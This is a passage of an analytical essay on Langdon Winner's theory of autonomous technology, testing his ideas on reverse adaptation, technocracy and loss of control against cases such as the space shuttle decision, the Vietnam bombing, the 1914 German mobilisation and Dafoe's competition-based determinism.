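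Suppose an aircraft company needs eight years to develop a bomber. It can stockpile aluminium in case of a shortage, but it has no similar protection against a new president, who may lose interest in bombers in the sixth year. The company's managers therefore have a strong reason to influence what presidents want. In Winner's terms, they treat the end as one more input to the plan. He concluded that beyond a certain level of development, freely chosen purposes become "a luxury that can no longer be permitted".

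The argument does not fully support the conclusion, because managers can also deal with uncertainty by staying flexible. A company that makes aluminium sheet can sell it to builders if the air force stops buying, so it has much less need to manage the government's wishes. The argument works best for organisations whose equipment and skills are expensive, slow to build and useless for anything else.

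### Five patterns of reverse adaptation

Winner described five ways in which large systems escape outside control, one of which is to control the markets they depend on. He relied on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had explained how big firms buy their suppliers, dictate terms to smaller companies or sign long contracts. In 1926, for example, General Motors bought the last two-fifths of Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, and no longer had to bargain with an outside company for them. Winner thought it nostalgic to believe that markets could still restrain such firms. But owning a supplier did not guarantee General Motors customers. Over the following decades it lost much of its American business to Japanese manufacturers, and in 2009 it filed for bankruptcy.

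Systems can also gain influence over the politicians and officials who are supposed to regulate them. Winner's examples included the railways. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, arguing that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision although it did little to regulate the railways. Winner thought that some public agencies were even better at influencing their overseers, and named the Army Corps of Engineers. Such influence need not last, however, and in 1911 the commission refused the railways' request for higher rates.

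A company can create the needs it serves. From the late 1950s, American power companies and appliance makers awarded a "Gold Medallion" to new houses that used electricity for everything, including heating. A family that bought one had wanted to be warm and now needed a great deal of electricity to do it. Winner accepted that people really have such needs, but argued that the needs are not independent of the company that meets them. He thought that although society has always shaped people's wants, nobody had previously done it so deliberately or on such a scale. Advertisers have less power than this suggests. Ford promoted its Edsel car heavily in 1957, after years of market research, and dropped it two years later because too few people wanted one.

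Managers who want their organisation to grow can also announce a threat or a shortage. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted many more intercontinental missiles, predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. By September 1961 American intelligence officials put the Soviet number at between 10 and 25. Winner did not think such warnings had to be lies. The people who issue them usually know much more than their audience and can choose what to publish. Outsiders can see a shortage, but they seldom know enough to ask about alternatives.

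In the 1970s, power companies spent millions advertising luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity while also warning of an energy crisis. Winner called this double reverse adaptation. It made sense for the companies because regulators allowed them to earn a set percentage on the capital they had invested. At 8 per cent, a company with $100 million of plant could earn $8 million a year, and a new $50 million power station would raise this to $12 million. Higher demand and fear of a shortage were both reasons to build the station. The companies' behaviour therefore depended on a rule that regulators could change. In 1982 California's regulators stopped letting the state's power companies keep extra revenue from higher sales, which removed much of the reason to promote consumption.

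### NASA after Apollo

In the last pattern, an organisation that has achieved its purpose looks for another. People normally put a tool away when they have finished with it, but Winner thought that NASA, after landing two men on the moon in July 1969, had looked for something else to do. Its proposals included a space shuttle, flights to Mars and aircraft that could take businessmen from the suburbs of San Francisco to Lake Tahoe. In his view, the argument behind all of them was that the team should be kept together.

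NASA's *55 Years Ago* reports that the agency planned a space station for twelve people by 1975, a base on the moon by 1976, a shuttle by 1977 and possibly a flight to Mars in the 1980s. In September 1969 a group under Vice President Spiro Agnew offered President Nixon three versions of this programme. The most ambitious would have more than doubled NASA's budget by 1980. Time's *Space* reported that a landing on Mars as early as 1983 would require spending $8 billion to $10 billion a year by the end of the 1970s.

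Nixon chose none of the three. NASA cancelled three of its remaining moon landings, two of them because its budget had shrunk. In January 1972 Nixon approved the shuttle, the only large part of the programme to survive at the time. The figures below come from The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset*.

| Year | Budget (billion dollars) | In 2025 dollars (billion) | Share of federal spending |
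|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 5.2 | 64.9 | 4.4% |
| 1969 | 4.0 | 42.9 | 2.3% |
| 1972 | 3.3 | 29.6 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 1.2% |
| 1980 | 5.2 | 23.6 | 0.8% |

NASA's budget fell by 44 per cent after inflation in the five years after the moon landing, which suggests that it could not set its own goals. Winner had suggested that if society considers a system important, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, people will support the purpose whatever its real value. This is too strong, since NASA asked for a space station, a moon base and a Mars mission and got none of them that decade. But the decline then stopped, and from 1974 to 1986 the budget stayed between $22 billion and $25 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA had won enough support to continue, though with a smaller programme than it wanted. Its satellites and scientific work would also have justified some of the money.

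Winner wrote that his patterns were not universal, and that organisations sometimes still choose means to suit ends in the traditional way. He hypothesised that reverse adaptation becomes more important as large systems take over more of life. He suggested testing this by working out how much of the federal budget, or of consumer spending, follows each model, but he did not carry out the test.

In August 1971 Caspar Weinberger, the deputy director of the White House budget office, sent Nixon a memorandum, *Future of NASA*, opposing further cuts to the space programme (Weinberger, 1971). He argued that the shuttle would produce useful science and cheaper space travel. He added that it would keep "hard-to-employ-elsewhere" scientists and technicians at work, and that NASA's teams would be very difficult to reassemble once they had broken up. The first argument starts from a purpose and the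 others start from the organisation, so an accountant could not say whether the money served the purpose or the organisation. The memorandum does show that Winner understood the politics well, because a budget official was using the argument that Winner attributed to NASA.

### Elster's objection to what systems "need"

Winner often writes that a system decides to control its own ends or discovers a crisis. He used "system" to mean a large combination of people and equipment, and he attributed the behaviour to the whole. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster attacked this kind of explanation in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982). His targets were Marxists who explain a policy by its benefits to capitalism, but his objection applies equally to anyone who explains a bomber by its benefits to the aerospace industry.

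Such explanations are respectable in biology, where natural selection supplies the mechanism. Birds have hollow bones because lighter skeletons made flight easier, and birds that had them left more offspring. Elster thought that social scientists seldom have a comparable mechanism, so they can identify a benefit but can't explain how it brought about its own cause. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he thought Marx's claims about the growth of productive forces did not count as explanations unless someone showed how individuals' economic and political choices produced that growth.

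Levine, Sober and Wright, in *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, accept only part of Elster's position. They deny that social theories can reduce everything to individuals, but agree that it is important to work out what individuals do. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation more boldly, arguing that people can have good evidence that something happens because of its benefits before they know how, as naturalists did before Darwin. To use this defence, Winner would have needed a long list of organisations that required a new mission and a record of how many got one. The American supersonic airliner would count against him, because Boeing needed the work and the project was still cancelled.

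### The shuttle explained by careers, budgets and votes

Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, gives enough detail to trace the decision to particular people rather than to the system. Many of them were worried about their jobs. At the height of the Apollo programme, NASA's contractors employed about 375,000 people on it, and few other employers wanted specialists in moon rockets. Eberhard Rees, who directed NASA's rocket centre in Alabama, hoped that the shuttle would have liquid-fuelled boosters because they would bring his centre more work. Boeing, which had built the first stage of the moon rocket, recommended a booster based on it. Lockheed, which made solid-fuel rockets, concluded that solid fuel was best. George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, wrote that the companies' advice was exactly what anyone would predict from their interests.

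These people could propose a shuttle but could not pay for it. In May 1971 the budget office proposed limiting NASA to $3.2 billion a year for five years. NASA's first design would have cost $10 billion to $12 billion to develop, and its engineers cut the cost to about $5.5 billion. Donald Rice, a budget office official, still wanted a smaller shuttle, and one of his economists argued that the existing Titan III rocket was cheaper than any shuttle.

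Nixon and his advisers also considered jobs and votes. In November 1971, a year before the presidential election, NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, told a White House aide that an early start on the shuttle would create 8,800 jobs by the end of 1972 and 24,000 by the end of 1973. Heppenheimer reports that John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic adviser, told an interviewer that unemployment in the states that decide elections made the space programme more important than its budget suggested. Nixon also liked astronauts, and he seemed so taken with the model shuttle Fletcher brought to their meeting that Ehrlichman wondered whether Fletcher would get it back.

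The shuttle's costs fell on people who had little reason to object. If the government spent $5.5 billion over eight years, that came to a little over $3 a year for each of about 210 million Americans. An engineer in California stood to lose his whole salary without the shuttle, so he was much more likely to write to his congressman about it than a taxpayer in Ohio was.

The pattern survives Elster's objection, at least in this case, because it can be explained without supposing that the aerospace system needed anything. Engineers wanted to keep their jobs, managers proposed work that suited their staff, and a president wanted votes where the engineers lived. The account also shows where the process could stop. NASA's managers gave up the liquid-fuelled boosters their rocket centre wanted because the estimates with them came to $5.9 billion or more and the budget office would not go above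 $5.5 billion. The supersonic airliner also had jobs and Nixon's enthusiasm behind it, but it would have been so noisy that people who lived near airports or under its route had a reason to organise against it.

The story is also less tidy when told through individuals. NASA's offices disagreed with one another, and Heppenheimer records that the head of one planning group complained in the late 1960s of "a definite failure to pull together". The result was not obviously foolish at the time, because NASA expected a flight to cost about $10 million. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA put the average at about $450 million, roughly eight times the estimate after inflation. Rice had looked hard for flaws in the forecast, and his own office suspected that the estimate of development costs was too low, but officials who wanted the shuttle for other reasons had not looked very hard.

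### Merton's goal displacement

The American sociologist Robert Merton had described something close to reverse adaptation in a 1940 essay on bureaucrats, calling it the displacement of goals. An organisation makes rules to help its staff achieve a purpose. It then trains them to follow the rules, promotes those who do, and pays them pensions for long and careful service. Eventually they follow a rule even when it defeats the purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with the American explorer Richard Byrd. Officials refused him American citizenship because his time in Antarctica had interrupted his residence in the United States.

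Merton saw the connection with technology, writing in a passage that Mars Hill Audio quotes beside Winner's term that technique turns means into ends, so that know-how acquires an ultimate value. But his idea differs from Winner's in what people do about the original goal. Balchen's officials had lost sight of why the residence rule existed, and they did not try to persuade anyone else to value it. NASA's managers knew they had reached the moon, and they asked the White House for a new goal.

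Merton's account has the advantage of explaining the behaviour through training, promotion and pensions. But his bureaucrats had no advanced technology, which raises the awkward question of whether technology is needed to explain reverse adaptation. Organisations with very little advanced technology also look for new missions. The American charity that raised money for polio research, now called the March of Dimes, had largely achieved its aim when Jonas Salk's vaccine proved effective in 1955. In 1958 it turned to birth defects. It had volunteers across the country and wanted to keep them.

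If a charity can behave like NASA, Winner has to explain what technology adds. Weinberger's phrase about scientists who are hard to employ elsewhere suggests an answer. A charity's volunteers can collect money for almost any cause, so they can change direction easily. Rocket engineers, test stands and launch pads are of little use except for launching rockets. The more specialised the equipment and skills are, the more their owners lose when a goal disappears, and the fewer new goals would prevent that loss. Reverse adaptation is common in organisations, and expensive, specialised technology probably makes it stronger.

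### Why Winner did not expect the state to take over

Ellul thought that the various technical systems would eventually come under one central authority, the state, because only the state could co-ordinate them. Winner agreed with most of what Ellul said about the growth of these systems but rejected this conclusion. He first pointed out that writers used "centralisation" for several different things. It can mean that a few large networks replace many small ones, as when local electricity companies merge. It can mean that orders within an organisation come from the top. Or it can mean that the state ends up controlling all the organisations, which does not have to happen when small networks give way to large ones.

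Social scientists had already collected evidence against strong central control. They found that branches of an organisation keep information to themselves and use it for their own purposes, and that rigid hierarchies do badly at work whose results nobody can specify in advance. Winner joked that if these theorists had been around in 1789, they would have invented a Bastille that stormed itself. He was not very impressed, because most large organisations were still trying to run themselves from the top.

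Winner's own objection came from reverse adaptation. By the time a society has a few enormous systems, the people who run each one have the means to influence politicians and good reasons to avoid outside control, so they will resist the final step that Ellul predicted. They may ask the state for money or favourable laws, but they do not give it control of their affairs in return.

The shuttle debate supports Winner here. NASA is part of the state, and the budget office works directly for the president. Even so, William Lilly, NASA's chief budget officer, told his staff that every answer to the budget office had to go through him. He later said that he and his colleagues had tried to embarrass its analysts in every way they could, according to Heppenheimer. But the budget office still set the limit on spending, and NASA kept to it when it chose its boosters. France went much further, nationalising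 most of its electricity industry in 1946, and Britain followed within two years. Winner's prediction fits the United States, where private companies and separate agencies were already powerful, better than it fits countries whose governments were willing to buy the companies.

### Technocracy without technocrats

If no central authority rules, the usual idea of technocracy as government by technical experts needs revising too. Researchers who looked for such a ruling group had found mixed evidence, and Winner thought they were looking for the wrong thing. The essay *Reframing Technocracy* notes that he wanted to replace the question "Who governs?" with "What governs?"

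Winner defines technocracy as a situation in which the condition of a society's technology dictates decisions that any intelligent person in office would have to make. These decisions may follow from the technological imperative, as when a country that depends on electricity has to find more of it, or from reverse adaptation, as with what Winner called "the endless crusade for a new manned bomber". A senator needs no training in engineering to see that a power cut would be a disaster or that a factory closure would cost votes. Winner thought that politicians regard giving way to these pressures as simple realism, and that socialists in office would do much the same as capitalists, a claim Marxists dispute.

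The definition has the merit of being testable, since we can check whether different people in the same position make the same decision. In the case of the shuttle they disagreed, so the condition of American technology did not settle the matter. Weinberger and Rice worked in the same office in the same year, and both were intelligent and well informed. Weinberger wanted to spend $400 million to $500 million a year more on NASA than the office had planned, while Rice fought for the smallest shuttle he could get. The plans Weinberger opposed would have eliminated or sharply reduced most of what remained of human spaceflight.

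Electricity fits Winner's definition much better. It is hard to imagine a minister of any party letting a large city lose power to save money. Millions of people depend on the grid every day, while almost nobody depended on a spacecraft that did not yet exist. Winner put the two kinds of decision under one heading, but his definition really fits only decisions about systems people already depend on, because officials can refuse a new bomber or a shuttle and survive politically.

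Winner's definition of technocracy is difficult to apply even to electricity. It depends on what people in office would have to do if they had accurate information, yet he had also argued that power companies select the information they publish to make expansion look necessary. Suppose a company forecasts a shortage in ten years and a minister approves five new power stations. If the forecast is right, almost any minister would have approved them. If the company has exaggerated, a minister with an independent forecast might have approved two and paid for better insulation. The minister who approved five believes he had no choice, but he cannot find out whether he was right unless someone else in the government can check the company's figures.

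## Complexity that nobody grasps and the loss of control

The minister who approved five power stations could not check the company's forecast himself. Winner thought that nearly everybody in a modern society is in this position about nearly everything. He was arguing against an old idea, held by Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, that people can be certain about geometry and the state because they draw the figures and make the state themselves. If Hobbes was right, people should understand the power grids they build better than they understand animals.

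### Why ignorance grows along with knowledge

Winner used the term "relative ignorance" for the amount of available knowledge that a person or organisation does not comprehend. It grows whenever knowledge accumulates faster than people can absorb it. An engineer who can master 50 techniques in her working life will not know 450 of the 500 in her field. If the field grows to 5,000, an equally able successor will not know 4,950.

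The writer Arthur Koestler described modern man as an "urban barbarian" who uses taps and light switches without caring how they work. Koestler blamed this ignorance on a refusal to take an interest. Winner replied that even a very curious person could learn only a tiny part of what he would need to know.

If chemists published ten thousand papers that nobody outside chemistry would ever need, everyone else would become relatively more ignorant, in Winner's sense, but would lose nothing. Relative ignorance does harm only when people need a particular piece of knowledge and cannot get it from someone they have reason to trust.

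Winner also went beyond his own definition when he wrote that people "actually know less and less" about what sustains them. A medieval farmer didn't know why his wheat rotted or why plague killed his children. But he understood his plough and could mend it, and nobody else understood the plague either. Modern people depend much more on things that others understand and they don't, which gives those others power over them.

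### How computers hide complexity

Winner used "manifest social complexity" to describe a society with so many specialised parts and connections that nobody can follow them all. When a customer sent money abroad in 1950, a clerk wrote to another bank, where a second clerk recorded the payment in a ledger. Neither clerk understood the whole banking system, but each could explain their own step.

When a computer takes over the clerks' work, the connections remain but nobody attends to each one. Winner called this "concealed electronic complexity", and his examples included banking, travel reservations and factory management. He did not show that the change made anything worse. Computers probably make fewer mistakes than clerks did, though outsiders find a computer's mistakes much harder to challenge.

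From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had previously kept paper accounts, which they could search for a missing entry. When Horizon showed a shortfall, they could not see how it had arisen, and the Post Office made them pay. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in the software could have caused such shortfalls. Fujitsu's engineers had known about some of the faults for years and had not told the sub-postmasters.

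### Whether anyone needs to understand the whole

Winner considered three reasons not to worry about this. One is that access to technology is enough. A passenger can fly with United Airlines without knowing how the airline works, and not having to know leaves her time for other things. Winner answered that this is mere utilization, in which people do a great deal but decide very little. He thought even the consumer movement wanted only products so good that buyers could stop thinking about them.

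This changes the subject from whether people can get what they need to whether they have any say in it. Winner was also unfair to the consumer movement. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) was largely about how American companies designed their cars, and Congress passed a car safety law the following year. Hardly any drivers had to learn about suspension, because a few people outside the car companies understood it and Congress listened to them.

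Another hope was that new intellectual tools would restore an overview. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy wanted a general systems theory, with mathematical laws that would hold for cells, machines and societies. It was meant to help specialists in different fields understand one another, but he eventually complained that systems theory had become one more academic specialism. Winner surveyed other candidates, including systems analysis and artificial intelligence, and found none that gave an intelligible picture of the whole.

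Winner set a very high standard for understanding. A finance minister can learn from a few pages of national accounts that output is falling, without knowing what any particular factory makes. Better tools also help people understand difficult material, though they help much less when someone is withholding information. Artificial intelligence has improved enormously since 1977, and a resident who doesn't understand her electricity tariff can now ask a language model to explain it, but she cannot learn from it what the company's forecasters left out of their published figures.

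The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody needs an overview. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he advised officials to consider only policies slightly different from existing ones, so that they have to understand only the choice in front of them. He called this strategy disjointed incrementalism. Lindblom thought that most important values have a "watchdog" somewhere in government. If the road builders neglect wildlife, for example, another agency will object and the two will bargain. He concluded that government as a whole takes more into account than any single planner could.

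Winner asked why all these bargains should add up to something good. Lindblom seemed to rely on a version of Adam Smith's invisible hand, and Winner suspected that there was a malevolent hand as well. His evidence was the modern city, where people had introduced every technical system to improve something but had also created a great deal of confusion. He did not explain how to tell beforehand whether the result would be good or bad.

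Suppose the fish in a river survive as long as the river carries no more than 100 tonnes of waste a year, and each new factory adds two tonnes a year. An agency that considers applications one at a time can approve fifty factories and see no harm, but the fifty-first kills the fish. Lindblom's method would have worked if the fish had started to decline after twenty factories and the fishermen had enough influence to make the agency stop. It fails when the damage comes suddenly and nobody has the job of adding up the waste. Lindblom said that some kinds of change have to be slow, and he did not claim that every interest had a strong enough watchdog.

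### Ellul on missing feedback

The fishermen's complaints are an example of feedback, which is information about results that leads to a change in whatever caused them. In *The Technological System*, Ellul argued that the technical system as a whole has no feedback. He insisted that correction has to happen at the source, so changing what factories do would be feedback, while cleaning the river below them only compensates for the pollution. His examples of projects pursued regardless of the results were Concorde, a refuse incinerator at Pau in south-west France, and cheap housing. Planners had built the same kind of housing for twenty years, although he considered it disastrous for its residents.

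Computers were important to Ellul's argument. Railways, telephones, power supplies and armed forces had developed separately, and he thought they became a single system only when computers let them exchange information constantly. He compared the computers to a nervous system. They could also record every kind of damage and help people trace its cause. But railways and power companies exchange information about trains and voltages, which doesn't show that the tenants of a housing estate are miserable. Somebody has to notice the misery, describe it in a form that planners can use, and get them to act on it. Ellul thought this would be very hard because the people who would have to do it were part of the system themselves.

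Ellul had hoped that people would use computers to direct technical growth during the 1970s. In *The Technological Bluff* (1990; French original 1988), he concluded that "the game is lost", because computer scientists had instead worked on things like theatre bookings and rocket guidance. In the same chapter, though, he described two kinds of unplanned feedback. Politicians and scientists speed up technical change. Politicians pay for research because they expect it to bring growth and better means of control, and scientists demand more powerful equipment. The economy slows technical change down, because research keeps getting more expensive. A country cannot buy every new scanner for its hospitals, offer very expensive surgery to everyone and still pay for enough beds.

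Ellul presented this as a further loss of control, but it is also a concession, because if costs restrain technical growth, the system had some feedback all along. Concorde is an example. Airlines found it too expensive, and the manufacturers built only twenty. The housing example was also out of date. In March 1973, four years before Ellul's earlier book appeared, the French minister responsible for housing restricted the construction of large estates, partly because of what they were like to live in. The correction was slow, but it was made at the source. Ellul was right that some effects are much harder to register than others. For example, a budget office will usually notice the high cost of an aircraft long before it notices that tenants are lonely.

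### Counting bridges in North Vietnam

Winner's main example of an organisation's inability to perceive the results of its own actions was the American bombing of North Vietnam. The bombing was meant to reduce the flow of men and supplies to the war in the South and weaken the North's will to fight. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that worked for the Pentagon, evaluated the bombing in the summer of 1966. Its experts concluded that as of July the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war at its current level.

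They also explained why the Pentagon's own reports had not made this obvious. Intelligence officers listed the physical damage from the bombing, such as wrecked bridges and railway lines, and assessed the fighting in the South separately. Nobody systematically examined how the damage affected the fighting.

Later figures in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) show how little could be learned from counting damage. By early 1969 American military and civilian agencies agreed that air strikes were destroying 20 to 35 per cent of the supplies that moved through Laos. But according to the CIA and civilian officials at the Pentagon, the Communist forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 lorryloads a day. If the North lost 35 per cent on the way, it had to send 23 lorryloads for 15 to arrive, which it could easily do because its traffic used less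 than 15 per cent of the roads' capacity. Pilots could truthfully report that they were destroying eight lorryloads a day while the enemy still received everything he needed. The military command in Saigon disagreed, maintaining that the North could not replace its losses.

The raids on petroleum stores, which began in June 1966, had a similar result. In the first month they reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of the North's bulk storage. The North Vietnamese dispersed their fuel and imported more of it in drums, and the Pentagon's historians found no evidence that the North was ever seriously short of fuel.

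The evidence so far supports Winner, but the bad news reached the top of the government quickly. In March 1966 the CIA reported that air attacks almost certainly could not meaningfully reduce the supplies reaching the South. In his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* of October 1966, Robert McNamara wrote that the bombing had neither significantly affected infiltration nor cracked the morale of the North's leaders, and that the intelligence agencies agreed. By then American aircraft were flying 12,000 attack sorties a month, three times as many as at the end of 1965. By McNamara's figures the sorties cost about $240 million a month, and he advised the president not to increase their number.

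The Joint Chiefs' staff also wrote in their own evaluation that the war was a single conflict and that nobody should assess its parts separately. This was close to the institute's complaint, but the staff still considered the air campaign directly and decisively important to success in the South. Officials could evidently agree to assess the war as a whole and still reach different conclusions.

### The railway timetable of August 1914

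On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser ordered the German army to mobilise. The army planned to fight on two fronts, with the first great attack in the west. Winner took his account of the mobilisation from Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962). By her figures, an army corps needed 140 trains for its men, horses and guns, and another 140 for its supplies. Forty corps therefore needed 11,200 trains, all running to a precise timetable.

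Later that day the Kaiser heard from his ambassador in London that Britain might keep France neutral. The Kaiser told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west and send the army against Russia. Moltke answered that the arrangements had taken a year and that, once settled, the plan "cannot be altered". Winner concluded that not even the Kaiser could stop the system of warfare he faced, although Winner mentioned that Tuchman cites evidence to the contrary.

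Her evidence came from Hermann von Staabs, a general who had headed the General Staff's railway section. Moltke's claim annoyed him so much that in 1925 he published a book arguing, with charts and tables, that the railways could have carried four of the seven western armies to the east by 15 August. Staabs was defending his old department, and he had years to work out what Moltke would have had to arrange in a few days, so the change might well have gone badly. But his book is good evidence that "cannot" was an exaggeration.

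The Kaiser did stop part of the advance for several hours by ordering the division at Trier not to enter Luxembourg. Late that night he learned that his ambassador had misunderstood the British, and he told Moltke to go ahead. The invasion resumed because there was no British offer, not because of the trains. Moltke had also chosen some of the inflexibility. In 1913 the General Staff had stopped updating its separate plan for sending most of the army against Russia.

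Historians have since become more careful about the term "Schlieffen plan". Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, wrote his memorandum around the end of 1905. It dealt with a war against France alone and included divisions that Germany did not have. In 1999 the American historian Terence Zuber argued that there had never been a Schlieffen plan, and that German generals had invented it after the war to excuse their defeat. Terence Holmes, Robert Foley and Annika Mombauer disputed this, and most specialists still think that Schlieffen intended a great sweep through Belgium. But specialists generally agree that Moltke changed Schlieffen's ideas considerably and that the plan of 1914 was Moltke's own.

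They are also sceptical of A. J. P. Taylor's 1969 suggestion that timetables caused the war. Marc Trachtenberg, for example, has argued that political leaders in 1914 understood well that mobilisation was likely to mean war, and ordered it anyway.

### How responsibility thins out

In a large organisation many people contribute a little to each result, and each can blame the others. Around 1970 a presidential panel that had studied the Department of Defense reported that it often could not find out where officials had made important decisions. Winner thought that large technical systems give everyone in them extenuating circumstances, and he used two trials to show how people use these as excuses.

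Winner discussed the court martial of Lieutenant William Calley, whose soldiers massacred civilians at the Vietnamese village of My Lai in 1968. Calley's defence argued that he was a mere cipher in the army's vast mechanism, while the officers above him claimed that they had not known what was happening. Winner observed that both closeness to the crime and distance from it served as excuses, so that "everyone is safe except the victims". Calley, convicted in 1971, was the only person found guilty over the massacre.

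But an army inquiry had found that the officers' ignorance was partly their own doing. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, had reported the killings on the day they happened, and senior officers failed to investigate properly or suppressed what they learned. This is close to what Winner called "plausible deniability", in which officials arrange in advance not to receive information so they can later truthfully say they did not know.

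The other trial was Adolf Eichmann's, in Jerusalem in 1961. Eichmann's lawyers called him a small cog in a large system. Winner rejected this excuse but still understated Eichmann's role when he wrote that Eichmann was in charge of a set of railway lines. Eichmann ran the Gestapo office that organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and he later boasted about it to sympathisers in Argentina. His judges reasoned that in a crime with so many participants, responsibility generally increases with distance from the person who does the killing. A court can therefore assign responsibility within a very large organisation if it has the records, the authority and the will.

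Winner suspected that automated weapons would weaken people's sense of responsibility even further. *The Air War in Indochina*, a study edited by Raphael Littauer and Norman Uphoff, describes an operator in an air-conditioned trailer hundreds of miles from the fighting who picks targets from sensor readings. His seismic detector cannot distinguish a lorry full of weapons from a school bus. A retired general told Littauer and Uphoff that in war games, officers using long-range weapons were much readier to use enormous firepower. This evidence is thin, as Winner more or less admitted, and the soldiers at My Lai shot people they could see, so being close to the victims does not always restrain killing.

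Winner's last example was about computer programs. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel had argued that a computer does only what its instructions tell it to do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought this was incomplete, because a programmer may set up a program that evolves without understanding its limits. He then does not fully know what the program will do, or deserve full credit for it. Winner pointed out that if the programmer cannot take full credit for a brilliant game of draughts, he apparently cannot take full blame for a disaster either.

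The argument is weaker for blame than for credit. A man who keeps a tiger cannot predict whom it will bite, but English law makes him pay for the injury because he chose to keep a dangerous animal. Similarly, a programmer who knowingly runs a program he does not understand is responsible for running it, even if he could not have foreseen the particular result. But Minsky's remark raises a problem that the two wars did not. The CIA's analysts knew that the bombing was achieving little, and Staabs knew about railways. If even the makers of a program do not understand it, which is largely true of today's AI models, there is no expert to consult.

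### Whether ignorance causes the loss of control

One way to test whether ignorance caused a loss of control is to ask what people would have done if they had understood the situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. They had the authority, equipment and motive to prevent this and lacked only a correct idea of what was happening, so in this case incomprehension did cause the loss of control.

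The Kaiser also could not check what Moltke told him about the railways, but this made little difference because the British offer was not real. If it had been, his ignorance might have made him miss a chance to avoid war in the west.

President Johnson, by contrast, supervised the bombing so closely that he once boasted that his commanders could not bomb an outhouse without his approval, and he had McNamara's memorandum. Gelb and Betts found in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that, with few exceptions, American leaders were realistic and pessimistic about their chances in the war. The policy itself caused some of the ignorance lower down. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's study noted that intelligence agencies tended to adjust their estimates as the pressure for more bombing grew.

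Johnson had reasons to keep bombing that did not depend on how many lorries got through. In April 1966 his military adviser, Maxwell Taylor, described the bombing as a "blue chip", to be given up only in exchange for something from the North. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records that this kind of thinking prevailed in the government until early spring 1968. Each major escalation also briefly raised morale in South Vietnam.

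Johnson also had critics who wanted more bombing. In August 1967 the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967) blamed the disappointing results on "overly restrictive controls" and on the policy of increasing the raids gradually. The subcommittee's chairman was John Stennis, a member of Johnson's own party. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b* covers that month under the heading "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation". Johnson could see from McNamara's figures that more bombing would achieve very little, but he still faced a senator who was ready to accuse him of bombing too little.

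## Competition as the force that selects technologies

Johnson continued a policy he doubted partly because political rivals were ready to punish him for stopping. Rivalry may also fill the largest gap in Ellul's account. His automatism of choice assumes that people judge methods by their efficiency, but people often dislike what an efficient method does to their lives. Skeletons from many regions, for example, suggest that early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers who lived there before them, yet farming spread over most of the inhabited world.

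The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), proposed that military and economic competition selects technologies, an account he called military-economic adaptationism. A group may refuse a technology for any reason, but if a neighbouring group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the first group must eventually adopt it too or lose land, trade and people to the neighbour. The historian Lynn White had written in 1962 that a new device opens a door without compelling anyone to go in. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Dafoe answered that competition "forces us through".

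### Which claims count as determinism

Dafoe first looked at how scholars used the term "technological determinism". He searched for it in three leading journals of technology studies and reviewed the 20 highest-ranked results from each. The writers mostly used the phrase to dismiss somebody else's claim. The sample is narrow, because economists and military historians, who are probably more sympathetic to determinism, mostly publish elsewhere.

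Bimber had wanted scholars to drop the term "technological determinism", but Dafoe preferred to use it for any claim that puts relatively great weight on technology's power to shape society or on its independence from human aims. Claims can therefore be more or less determinist.

Dafoe described several kinds of determinist claim to 80,000 Hours. One, technological politics, is that people build their political aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. Such streets shape society, but the planners remain in control. In Hughes's account of momentum, people have much less control once a system has matured. In Winner's account of drift, nobody is in control, but the results have no consistent direction. None of these explains why transport has become faster, buildings taller and supplies of energy larger over thousands of years.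 Dafoe used competition to explain such trends.

### Why longer studies find less choice

Dafoe also noticed that scholars' conclusions depend on the scale at which they study technology. Those who follow engineers and managers from meeting to meeting usually conclude that people's ideas and decisions shaped the technology, while those who compare whole societies over centuries usually conclude that individual decisions made little difference. He thought both could be right about what they studied.

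Suppose a society refuses a powerful weapon, and each year it has a 2 per cent chance of being at war with an enemy who uses it. A historian who studies ten years has an 82 per cent chance of finding that the refusal did no harm. For a historian who studies 200 years, that chance is less than 2 per cent. The first will probably describe a free choice and the second an unavoidable defeat, although the risk was the same every year.

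Dafoe compared the determinist to someone who notices that the tides follow the moon before anybody can explain why. Experts on wind and waves would be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because it lacked a mechanism. The comparison is too generous, because people could predict tides fairly well before Newton explained them, whereas nobody can predict the year in which a country will adopt conscription. A pattern this loose needs a mechanism much more urgently, and Dafoe offered one.

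### How two states adopt what neither wants

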